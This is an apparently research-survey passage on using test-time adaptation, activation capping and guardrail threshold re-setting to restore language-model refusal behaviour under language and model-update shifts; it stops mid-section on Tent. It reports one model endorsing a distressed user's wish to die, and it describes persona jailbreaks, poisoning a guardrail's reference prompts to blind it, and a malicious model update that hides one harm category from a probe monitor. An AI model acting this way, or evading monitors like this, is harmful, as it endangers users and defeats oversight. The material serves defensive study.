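# Test-time adaptation as a way to repair alignment after deployment shifts

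## What test-time adaptation changes, and what repairing alignment would require

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that change a model after deployment, using the inputs it receives. Developers usually train a model, evaluate it, and then run it unchanged. This works while the inputs resemble the training data, but inputs often change, as when fog obscures a camera's view, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a chatbot becomes popular in a country whose language was a tiny part of its training text. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, whose accuracy drops under such changes. The methods usually have to work without correct answers for the new inputs.

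Language-model assistants are trained to refuse harmful requests and help with legitimate ones, but in a related weakness, this behaviour can weaken when inputs drift away from the training and test prompts. Adaptation might restore the behaviour, but it might also erode it, since the adapted model is no longer the one developers tested before release. Here, the *source model* is the model as evaluated, before any adaptation, and the *test stream* is the sequence of inputs received in use.

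### The update and its design choices

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write all such methods in one form:

> new state = Update(old state; test inputs, outside feedback)

"State" covers anything in the running system that the method can write to and then reuse, including the weights, the running averages some networks use to normalise their internal activations, a learned prompt, a small add-on module, or a memory of past cases. The outside feedback can be empty, as it is for most methods. Update can be gradient descent, but it can also be overwriting an average or adding an entry to a memory.

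The definition excludes two related practices. The first is retraining, in which an operator might collect a month of logs and fine-tune the next version on them in a separate, offline process. The distinction matters a good deal for safety because retraining gives the developer a natural moment to evaluate the new model, while test-time adaptation takes effect at once. The second is what Niu and colleagues call test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on an answer by reasoning for longer or sampling several candidates. The weights stay fixed, and usually nothing carries over to the next question. Hybrids exist, such as a model that samples many answers and then trains on the most common one.

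The designer of a test-time adaptation method has to choose what drives the update, which part of the system it changes, and how long the change lasts.

The *adaptation signal* is the quantity that drives the update. Niu and colleagues sort signals into five families: the model's confidence; agreement between its predictions on altered copies of an input; success at a side task, such as filling in a hidden part of the input; the model's own predictions used as if they were correct answers (*pseudo-labels*); and outside feedback from tools, an environment or users. The first four normally need only the model and its inputs, and each relies on an assumption that can fail. Confidence helps only if confident predictions are mostly right, and agreement helps only if the alteration preserves the right answer. Mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows, but rewording a request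 can change how harmful it is.

Test-time adaptation can change a few normalisation values or the whole network. Changing more can correct more but also break more, so Niu and colleagues advise changing the smallest part that captures the expected shift. Computing requirements also favour a smaller scope. They quote 5,165 MB of memory for a standard gradient-based method on a mid-sized vision model, against 832 MB for running the model without adaptation.

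Adaptation methods differ in how long their changes last. *Episodic* adaptation is undone after each input or task, while *continual* adaptation stays in place so that later updates build on it. Continual adaptation can accumulate useful experience, but it can also accumulate errors until the model eventually collapses. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In ordinary continual learning, the model gets worse at an earlier training task, whereas in continual test-time adaptation it loses general properties that its developers had validated before deployment. This distinction carries over well to assistants, where one such property is refusing harmful requests.

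### Preparing for adaptation, or adapting a finished model

*Test-time training* needs preparation before deployment. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with an image classifier in which a shared stem extracts features for two branches. One branch names the object, and the other predicts whether the picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The model is trained on both tasks together. In use, the system rotates each new picture itself, so no human has to label the angle. It takes ten small gradient steps on the rotation task, which change the shared stem, and then names the object. The standard version discards the change afterwards, while an online version takes one step per picture and keeps it.

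Whether this helps depends on how closely the side task is related to the main one. On a set of video frames, adaptation raised a two-branch model's accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left its accuracy on airplanes at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues found that most of the airplane frames had black margins, which revealed the rotation, and that a plane in open sky often has no obvious upright orientation. Later work tries to strengthen the connection between the tasks. *CTA* (2025), for example, aligns the side-task model with the supervised one before deployment so that their gradients conflict less.

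*Fully test-time adaptation* adapts a finished model without any special preparation during training, most often by making the model more confident in its own predictions. A company that deploys somebody else's assistant usually has only this option, because it cannot go back and add a second branch to the training run.

### What to measure

A few measurements can test whether a repair has restored aligned behaviour. The *harmful-answer rate*, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of legitimate requests. Many deployments also run a *guardrail classifier*, a separate model or probe that flags harmful requests or replies. Its *operating point* is the pair of false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use.

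A model's harmful-answer rate means little without its refusal rate on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, report both rates for three instruction-tuned language models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text but only 43.9% in those with little, which puts their harmful-answer rates at about 12% and 56%. In the low-resource languages, they refused an average of only 9.8% of harmless requests, so they were still following instructions but were much worse at declining harmful ones.

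A drop in harmful responses does not always mean that a model refuses more often, because some harmless responses are failed attempts to answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that, across four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful responses fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, while the share of responses in which the model failed to produce a working answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. An adaptation method that made such a model more fluent could therefore raise its rate of harmful responses without changing its tendency to refuse.

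### Covariate, label and concept shift

Maharana and colleagues define the types of shift by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes, where x is an input and y is the right response to it. Their examples come from driving and medicine, but the definitions apply easily to an assistant.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right response to each input, given by p(y | x), stays the same. For example, if users start writing in Swahili, the model should refuse a request for help breaking into a neighbour's bank account, just as it should in English.

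Under *label shift*, the class proportions p(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, a guardrail might flag 90% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests are harmful, it raises 900 correct flags and 90 false ones. If only 100 are harmful, it raises 90 correct flags and 99 false ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong even though its detection and false-positive rates have not changed. The mix of harms can also shift. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes harm categories that made up 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the evaluation prompts. Before training with the paper's method, language models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the prompts in those categories, compared with 16.5% in the well-represented ones.

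Under *concept shift*, the right response to the same input changes, so p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. For example, a pharmacy chain has its assistant refuse questions about maximum doses, then opens the service to its pharmacists and wants those questions answered.

Real deployments mix the three kinds of shift. A new language often means users in a new country, and Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, notes that which requests should be refused varies with culture and law, so part of what looks like covariate shift may be concept shift.

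### Two ways for alignment to fail

When an assistant answers a harmful request in Yoruba that it would refuse in English, two things may have gone wrong. In an *elicitation failure*, the model still represents the right response, but the unfamiliar input does not evoke it. In a *missing-target failure*, the model does not represent the right response, because training never taught it or the operator has since changed the policy.

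*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates on encoded prompts don't show whether a model still recognizes harm, which determines the repair it needs. If recognition is intact, the repair belongs in the step from recognition to refusal. If recognition has degraded, the model needs more or better safety data. Researchers therefore look at the activations inside the model to distinguish the two cases.

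Aziz and colleagues found good evidence of elicitation failure. They averaged a model's internal activations over harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference as a "harmfulness direction". Projecting a new prompt's activations onto that direction gives the prompt a harmfulness score. In low-resource languages the score still separated harmful from harmless prompts far better than chance, but harmful prompts scored lower, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. Adding the direction back into the activations restored refusal in many settings, though not for every prompt. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that five model families have separate internal directions for recognising harm and for refusing, and showed that recognition can persist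 when refusal fails.

Ivanova's results look more like a case where the target for adaptation is missing. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, complied with 92.0% of harmful prompts in Tajik and 87.9% in Bashkir, against 4.9% in English. In Tajik and Bashkir, harmful and harmless prompts barely formed separate clusters inside the model. On a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means tight, distant ones, English scored 0.356, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 1%, but compliance in Tajik and Bashkir stayed above 40%.

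The model may still have some notion of harm in Tajik, because a clustering score measures how the activations group overall, and a single direction can separate two groups that overlap in nearly every other. Yoruba, the only low-resource language in both studies, clustered poorly in Ivanova's (0.085), but it and every other low-resource language that Aziz and colleagues tested stayed well above chance on their score. The models also differed in size. There is probably no sharp line between the two failures, and the same language can show some of each.

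This distinction determines what unlabelled inputs can do. They may be enough to repair an elicitation failure, because the right response is already in the model. For example, a stream of Yoruba requests shows where Yoruba activations lie relative to English ones, and a method could use that to shift them back or to lower a threshold. But if the harmfulness scores in a stream fall, the scores alone do not always show whether the language is unfamiliar or fewer of the requests are harmful. The threshold should drop in the first case and stay the same in the second.

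When the target is missing, unlabelled inputs carry no information about what is wanted. Suppose two pharmacy chains use the same assistant and have the same traffic, but one permits dosage questions and the other forbids them. Without outside feedback, Update receives the same starting state and the same inputs at both chains, so it returns the same new state. Whatever the method, that state is wrong for at least one of them. If each chain writes its policy into the prompt, the inputs differ and the model only has to follow an instruction. Otherwise the information has to come from outside feedback.

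### Whether an update pushes the right way

Suppose the information is there. The update can still move the model in the wrong direction, and a short calculation says when. Let the *true loss* L measure what is wanted, for example by penalising harmful answers and refusals of legitimate requests. Let the *proxy loss* P be what the method can compute and lowers instead. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L or ∇P, lists how steeply it rises as each adjustable number in the model increases. The method takes a step of size η down the proxy gradient, from θ to θ − η∇P. Any small move d changes L by about ∇L · d, the sum of the products of matching entries. Putting d = −η∇P gives

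> change in true loss ≈ −η (∇L · ∇P)

The true loss falls if the dot product is positive and rises if it is negative, even though the proxy loss falls as intended in both cases.

Suppose a model has two adjustable parameters, the true loss has a gradient of (2, 1), and the step size is 0.1. A proxy gradient of (1, −1) has a dot product of 2 − 1 = 1 with the true gradient, so the step lowers the true loss by about 0.1. A proxy gradient of (−1, 1) has a dot product of −2 + 1 = −1, so the step raises the true loss by about 0.1. The proxy loss falls by about 0.2 in both cases (0.1 times the squared length of the proxy gradient, which is 2), so an operator who watches only the proxy loss could not tell them apart.

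For an assistant it helps to split the true loss into its parts. Say that the gradient (2, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) from harmful answers and (−1, 1) from over-refusal:

| Proxy gradient | Proxy loss | True loss | Harmful-answer part | Over-refusal part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The "good" update makes the model refuse more legitimate requests. The bad update follows the over-refusal gradient exactly, roughly as it would if the only signal were user complaints about refusals.

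The approximation holds for small steps, and Sun and colleagues give a precise version. If L is smooth, so that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β, then

> L(θ − η∇P) ≤ L(θ) − η (∇L · ∇P) + (βη²/2) ‖∇P‖²

where the last term is the price of overshooting. Suppose that the dot product exceeds some ε > 0 and that no gradient is longer than G. Then a step of η = ε/(βG²) lowers the true loss by at least ε²/(2βG²). Sun and colleagues prove their theorem for convex losses, which those of deep networks are not, so they also checked the idea on their image classifier. Over 75 test sets of corrupted pictures, the dot product between the rotation gradient and the true gradient correlated with the improvement in error at 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one.

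Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, took a similar measurement for a method that raises confidence, again on image classifiers. They divided the dot product by the squared length of the true gradient. On three benchmarks the average was positive, and the method improved accuracy on all 15 types of corruption. When they made neighbouring inputs in the stream strongly related, the measure fell to −0.028, accuracy dropped by 12.65%, and no corruption type improved. The measure's sign seems more informative than its size, at least between datasets, since the benchmark with the weakest alignment (0.066) showed the largest gain (22.96%).

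In their theory, when the proxy is well aligned, recovery time after a shift grows with the inverse square of the alignment strength. In a simple simulation, halving that strength from 0.10 to 0.05 raised recovery time from 77 steps to 322. A persistent bias in the proxy leaves an error that further adaptation cannot remove.

The sign is not a fixed property of a method, either. It depends on the model: *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows the proxy and true gradients drifting apart as structured pruning removes more of a network, sometimes until they oppose each other. An operator who serves a slimmed-down copy of a model therefore cannot assume that results for the full one carry over. It also depends on the order of the stream. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, recomputed an image classifier's normalisation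 averages on each incoming batch and averaged its predictions over mirrored copies. This worked well when the pictures arrived mixed or grouped by style. When they arrived grouped by class, accuracy was 22.58%, against 50.88% for the unchanged model. (Swapping averages is not a small gradient step, so the formula does not apply directly, and one has to compare the true loss before and after.)

Applying the test to an assistant requires labels, because ∇L depends on the correct responses and an operator can't compute the dot product from the unlabelled stream alone. The operator would need a sample of harmful and legitimate requests from the new conditions, with the correct response marked for each. This sample can probably be much smaller than a training set. Zhang and colleagues used sparse labels only to choose between the unchanged model and the altered predictions for each batch, which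 brought accuracy on the class-grouped stream back to 51.28%.

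## Re-centring activations and re-setting thresholds

The simplest way to adapt a model is to correct its activations without training it. Fog, a new scanner or an unfamiliar language changes the typical size and spread of the activations, but the later layers were trained on the old values. A method can measure the new size and spread and rescale the activations to match the old ones, or it can move the threshold that turns a score into a decision. The adaptation signal is the distribution of the activations or scores, which doesn't show which answers are right. These methods therefore assume that the distribution changed because conditions are unfamiliar, not because people are asking for different things.

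### Replacing stored averages

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation. During training, the network keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations in each channel (one learned feature, such as a kind of edge). Once deployed, it converts each activation a to (a − μ)/σ. AdaBN, a 2016 method, recomputes μ and σ on unlabelled data from the new conditions without changing the weights.

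Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear pictures, and fog turns every value a into 0.5a + 2. The mean becomes 7 and the standard deviation 1. An object that produced 12 in clear weather now produces 8. With the old statistics, the network converts 8 to (8 − 10)/2 = −1, as if the feature were weaker than average. With the new statistics, it converts 8 to (8 − 7)/1 = +1, the same result 12 gave in clear weather.

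Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues tested this correction in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (2025) on ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificially corrupted photographs. They recomputed the statistics for each batch of 128 pictures. At medium corruption, the correction raised the accuracy of a common image classifier from 41.6% to 53.1%.

The correction goes wrong when the averages move for another reason. A batch that contains only dogs also has unusual averages, and subtracting them removes part of the evidence that the pictures show dogs. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than half when pictures arrived grouped by class. Every input in a batch also affects μ and σ, so an adversarial input can change the predictions for the others in the batch.

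Most language models can't use AdaBN directly. They normalise each token's activations separately and have no stored averages to replace.

### Matching the whole distribution

Mehrbod and colleagues' own method, adaptive quantile recalibration, does not depend on the type of normalisation. Before deployment, it runs 10,000 training images through the network and stores the 0th to 100th percentiles of each channel's activations. In use, it computes the same percentiles for each incoming batch and maps one set onto the other. If x lies between the batch percentiles rⱼ and rⱼ₊₁, and the stored percentiles are qⱼ and qⱼ₊₁, then

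> new value = qⱼ + (x − rⱼ) × (qⱼ₊₁ − qⱼ) / (rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ)

Percentile matching maps a value halfway between the batch's 80th and 81st percentiles to the point halfway between the stored 80th and 81st percentiles. Matching the mean and standard deviation can only undo a shift and a stretch. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, Mehrbod and colleagues prove that matching percentiles undoes any distortion that preserves the order of values within each channel.

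The extra gain was modest, with accuracy on the classifier above rising from 53.1% to 54.4%. The method also worked on networks without batch normalisation, where it raised one vision transformer's accuracy from 60.0% to 63.8%. On a third network, it improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 54.5% to 50.9%. The method is episodic, since each batch starts from the same stored percentiles.

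The extremes of the distribution caused the most trouble. A small batch rarely contains the highest and lowest values, so it gives poor estimates of the 0th and 100th percentiles. In one comparison, averaging the extremes over many small samples of training data raised accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7%, while clipping values outside the 1st and 99th percentiles cut it to 3.4%. This matters for guardrails because a threshold that flags 1% of benign requests lies in the same part of the distribution.

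Mehrbod and colleagues tested only image classifiers. On an assistant, the method would also have a problem with label shift. Suppose a channel ranks requests perfectly by harmfulness, and 10% of the requests used to compute the stored percentiles were harmful, but 40% of the current batch is harmful. The mapping sends only the top 10% of the batch to the old harmful range, so three quarters of the harmful requests land in the old benign range.

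### Holding activations in their normal range

A more cautious approach is to correct only the activations that stray too far. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies this to chat models that drift out of their usual helpful character.

Each model first played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate, and answered the same 240 questions in each. Its activations were recorded in these roles and when it answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the direction v given by the average activation when the model answered as itself minus the average over the roles it fully played. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ of an activation h onto v measures how close the model is to its default character.

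The intervention, *activation capping*, puts a floor τ under the projection:

> h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ is 5, a projection of 3 gives a minimum of −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. A projection of 8 gives a minimum of 0, so nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their recordings, roughly where the average default answer lies, and applied the floor at several neighbouring layers (46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B).

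Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask the model to take on a harmful persona. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, which would still leave about a quarter to a third of the prompts working. It did not lower scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but none of the four measures over-refusal. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the result is the best of many settings.

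The models also drifted without jailbreaks. In simulated conversations, they stayed near their default character when helping with code, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to die. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping on, the model recognised the distress and suggested that the user contact other people.

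Capping as they built it isn't quite test-time adaptation, since v and τ stay fixed whatever the inputs. That makes it predictable, but it also means that the "normal range" is the range in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction for Qwen3-32B in English and 30 other languages. In all 30, the default state lay below the English floor, generally further below in languages with less text on the web. An English cap would therefore alter the model's ordinary answers in those languages even when nothing had gone wrong.

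Such a push need not be harmful. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model towards the assistant end of the axis in nine languages, the rate at which it helped with harmful requests under a persona jailbreak fell from 51.1% to 22.9%. Strong steering worked about equally well with the English direction and with each language's own, even though some of these differed a good deal from the English one (cosine similarity was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili). So the direction seems to carry over to new languages better than the threshold does.

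### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking survives

Guardrail classifiers have the same weakness. Suppose a guardrail's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for benign requests and 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign requests and 75% of harmful ones.

Researchers often summarise such a classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Here it is 0.98. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the threshold does not affect it.

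Now suppose conditions change and every score s becomes 1.2s + 0.5. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. But benign scores now have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and 6.4% of them exceed 2.33. Among 10,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, the number of false flags rises from 99 to about 630. Moving the threshold to 1.2 × 2.326 + 0.5 = 3.29 restores both original rates.

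Suppose instead that benign scores stay put and the mean harmful score falls from 3 to 1.5, perhaps because people have found a new way to phrase harmful requests:

| Situation | Threshold | AUROC | Benign requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.33 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Every score becomes 1.2s + 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.98 | 6.4% | 93% |
| The same, threshold re-set | 3.29 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
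| Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 2.33 | 0.86 | 1% | 20% |

Checks on benign requests cannot detect the last case, because nothing about those requests has changed. Changing the threshold cannot fully repair it either. Lowering the threshold to 0.83 brings detection back to 75%, but the guardrail then flags 20% of benign requests.

The total number of flags isn't enough to determine whether the guardrail is still working. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the flagged share falls from about 1.7% to 1.2%. It would fall just as far if the guardrail were working well and the harmful share had dropped from 1% to about 0.26%.

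### Frozen guardrails after a model update

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far real thresholds move when the model changes. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise harmful prompts from a language model's internal activations, and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the language model with an updated version and kept the same inputs, probe and threshold. Operators face this situation when a supplier updates the model underneath an existing guardrail.

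Shire and Kim studied 18 cells, each testing one update on one dataset of prompts. All the models were open-weight, with at most 9 billion parameters. In the first nine cells, where most of the updates turned a base model into an instruction-following one, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the other nine, where most of the updates were to models that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The prompts were also formatted differently in the two groups, so the contrast may not be due to the kind of update.

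The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. Detection also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so the guardrail had become too strict, yet AUROC slipped only from 0.917 to 0.911. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, cutting detection from 73.8% to 36.5% while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator watching AUROC would have seen two small declines and would not have known that the first guardrail was raising far more false alarms and the second was missing about half of what it used to catch.

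Some of the extra flags affect users who ask harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts of this kind, the first Mistral update raised the share flagged at one middle layer from 5.3% to 48.0%.

Safety training can make the problem worse. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. Measured on a logarithmic scale, fine-tuning on safety data moved the false-positive rate more than five times as far from its target as fine-tuning on general instructions did. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe associates with harm, though they ran each kind of fine-tuning only once.

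#### Checking for damage without new labels

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, had already found that fine-tuning often makes frozen probes stale, and that the signal usually survives but no longer lines up with the probe. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or fallen below 0.70. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cells meets either criterion.

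Shire and Kim propose a check that looks at the threshold. The operator keeps the benign prompts that originally set it, runs them through the updated model, and computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update (μ₀, σ₀) and after it (μ₁, σ₁). If Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z, and T is the threshold, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

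> G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. When every score s becomes 1.2s + 0.5, G is 6.4%/1% = 6.4, which raises the alarm. When only the harmful mean falls, G is 1, so there is no alarm.

Shire and Kim tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. It flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly left 89.8% of the others unflagged. A rule based on Duan's criteria flagged 1.9% of the damaged cases. A general statistical test for any change in the score distribution flagged 96.6% of them, but left only 54.3% of the undamaged cases unflagged, because many changes in the distribution have little effect on the false-positive rate at the threshold.

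The mean and standard deviation also explain most of the damage. Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second group in advance, and in 90.5% of 63 cases from that group, these two numbers accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Among the 22 cases that had moved noticeably, the two numbers did so in 77.3%, compared with 40.9% for a shift in the mean alone. Real updates therefore look much like the worked example, which combines a shift and a stretch.

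### Re-setting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the operator runs about 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine cells of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Re-setting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. After the first Mistral update, detection at the re-set threshold was 35.1%, down from 39.6%. In most other cells it stayed close to its old level or rose. The operator also needs the text of the stored prompts, not just their old scores, to score them again on the new model.

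*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a fuller version for security software. Each new release gets its own conversion from raw scores to a common scale, fitted on benign examples, so that a calibrated score of 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. Customers can then keep their settings from one release to the next.

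Duan's preferred repair, which maps the new model's activations back to the old model's, was less reliable for this purpose. It preserved AUROC in all of Shire and Kim's tests, but with one of the two kinds of map they tried, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every cell.

#### Live traffic as the reference

An operator without stored prompts might use live traffic instead, which would make the repair a true case of test-time adaptation. Shire and Kim tested two ways of doing this, and both depend heavily on the proportion of harmful requests in the traffic.

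The first applies AdaBN's idea to the probe. Before scoring a prompt, the probe standardises the prompt's features using the means and standard deviations of its training prompts, half of which were harmful. Recomputing these statistics worked fairly well on a mix that was also half harmful. On traffic with 1% harmful prompts, it pushed the false-positive rate to between 5 and 24 times its target, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine cells.

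In the worked example, scores from a half-harmful set of requests have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.80, so the threshold of 2.33 lies 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. Scores from traffic with 1% harmful requests have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1.04, so keeping the threshold 0.46 standard deviations above the mean lowers it to 0.51. About 30% of benign requests score higher than this, so the correction would multiply false positives by 30 even if nothing had changed.

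The second method keeps the share of flagged traffic constant. It finds where the old threshold ranked among the scores of past traffic and puts the new threshold at the same rank among the scores of new traffic. When the harmful share stayed at 1%, the false-positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. Detection fell to between 20.5% and 32.0% when the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, and was below 7% when the harmful share was 25%.

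This repair raises the threshold when harmful requests surge, which is when a guardrail matters most. The guardrail in the example flags about 174 of every 10,000 requests when 100 are harmful. If 500 are harmful and the higher threshold keeps it at 174 flags, it can catch at most 35% of the harmful ones.

#### Ten bad prompts in a thousand

Stored benign prompts avoid both problems, but only if nobody tampers with them. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt reference set with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest after the update. The re-set guardrail then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

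This happens because the rule allows 1% of the reference prompts, which is ten, to score at or above the threshold. The ten planted prompts use up that allowance, so the threshold rises above every benign prompt's score to the lowest planted score. In the worked example, the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 harmful prompts have scores of about 5.3 or higher, so a threshold of 5.3 detects about 1% of harmful requests. An operator who tested the new threshold on the poisoned set would find that it flags exactly 1% of the prompts, as intended. In four of the nine cells, replacing just five prompts lowered detection by at least 10 percentage points.

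The attacker would have to supply the reference prompts or be an insider who can edit them. Shire and Kim assumed this access and did not show that anybody has it. They drew their planted prompts from public datasets, so the attack requires no skill in writing new ones.

Shire and Kim also studied an attacker who controls the model update itself and wants to hide one category of harm from the guardrail. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts: detection in that category fell by at least 10 percentage points at both the old and re-set thresholds, while AUROC and the check on benign prompts looked normal. The attack deliberately produces the case in which only harmful scores fall. A small, secret set of labelled harmful prompts, between 47 and 99 per category, exposed it. Shire and Kim devised this test after seeing the attack, and they did not try it against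 attackers who know about it.

### When the inputs change instead

Re-setting a threshold after a model update needs no new labels, because a benign prompt is still benign when the model changes. When the inputs change, however, the stored prompts are no longer typical of the traffic. English prompts cannot show how a guardrail scores benign requests in Yoruba, so the operator needs a set of Yoruba requests known to be benign, which is effectively labelled data. Berlin's method has the same requirement, since it relies on benign traffic staying fairly stable while malicious traffic changes. For a new language, translating the stored prompts may be an easy way to get such a set. Translation should usually preserve the labels, though the translated prompts may not resemble what Yoruba speakers actually write.

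Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, compare what can be repaired under different shifts. They study gates that act on a prediction only when its score is high enough and otherwise abstain. The target is for at least 90% of the predictions acted on to be correct. They tested the gates on models that sort requests to a virtual assistant by purpose, including some requests for things the assistant cannot do.

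In the first test, the share of these out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, a label shift. The old threshold's precision (the share of accepted predictions that were correct) dropped to 75.3%. Reweighting the old labelled data to match the new proportions brought precision back to 93.5%, but the gate then acted on only 45.5% of requests. This version assumed the new proportions were known exactly. When the method had to estimate them from unlabelled data, the gate acted on 68.7% of requests, but its precision was only 86.7%, short of the target.

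Priye and colleagues then kept the requests the same but turned some confident, correct predictions into errors, as a change of policy might. Reweighting cannot help with this form of concept shift because the inputs look the same as before. With a 5% shift, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, while the gate acted on about half of the requests. With a 10% shift, recalibrating on fresh labels yielded no certifiable threshold, and the gate stopped acting. Monitoring was slow even with labels for 5% of the traffic, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes of the system only 11.3% of the time.

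These experiments concern the correctness of predictions, not harm, but the underlying limit is general. Shire and Kim cite a 2026 result on probes that predict a model's errors: no method that uses only unlabelled scores can produce accurate probabilities after every possible update. As with the two pharmacy chains, two updates can produce identical scores but different error rates, and such a method cannot distinguish them.

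Re-setting a threshold on benign prompts is consistent with this result. It is meant to correct only the false-positive rate, which depends only on benign scores, and the operator already knows that the stored prompts are benign. To restore the detection rate, the operator would also need prompts known to be harmful.

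## Making the model more confident in its own predictions

Re-centring activations and re-setting thresholds do not change the model's weights. Among the methods that do, one of the most widely used families adjusts the weights to increase the model's confidence in its own predictions on the new inputs. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on image classifiers.

### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which most later ones build. It measures confidence by entropy:

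> H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the classes and p is the probability the model gives each one. A classifier that gives three animals probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of 0.39. At 40%, 30% and 30% the entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Tent works through the test stream in batches and repeats four steps:

1. Run the batch through the network, normalising each channel with the batch's own mean and standard deviation, as AdaBN does, and output the predictions.
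2. Compute the average entropy of those predictions.
3. Compute how that average depends on each channel's scale γ and shift β, the two learned numbers that turn a normalised activation x into γx + β.
4. Move every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy, and keep the change.

Tent updates only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. When Wang and colleagues let it update all the weights, it never beat the unadapted model. Tent predicts on each batch before updating on it, so an update only affects later inputs.

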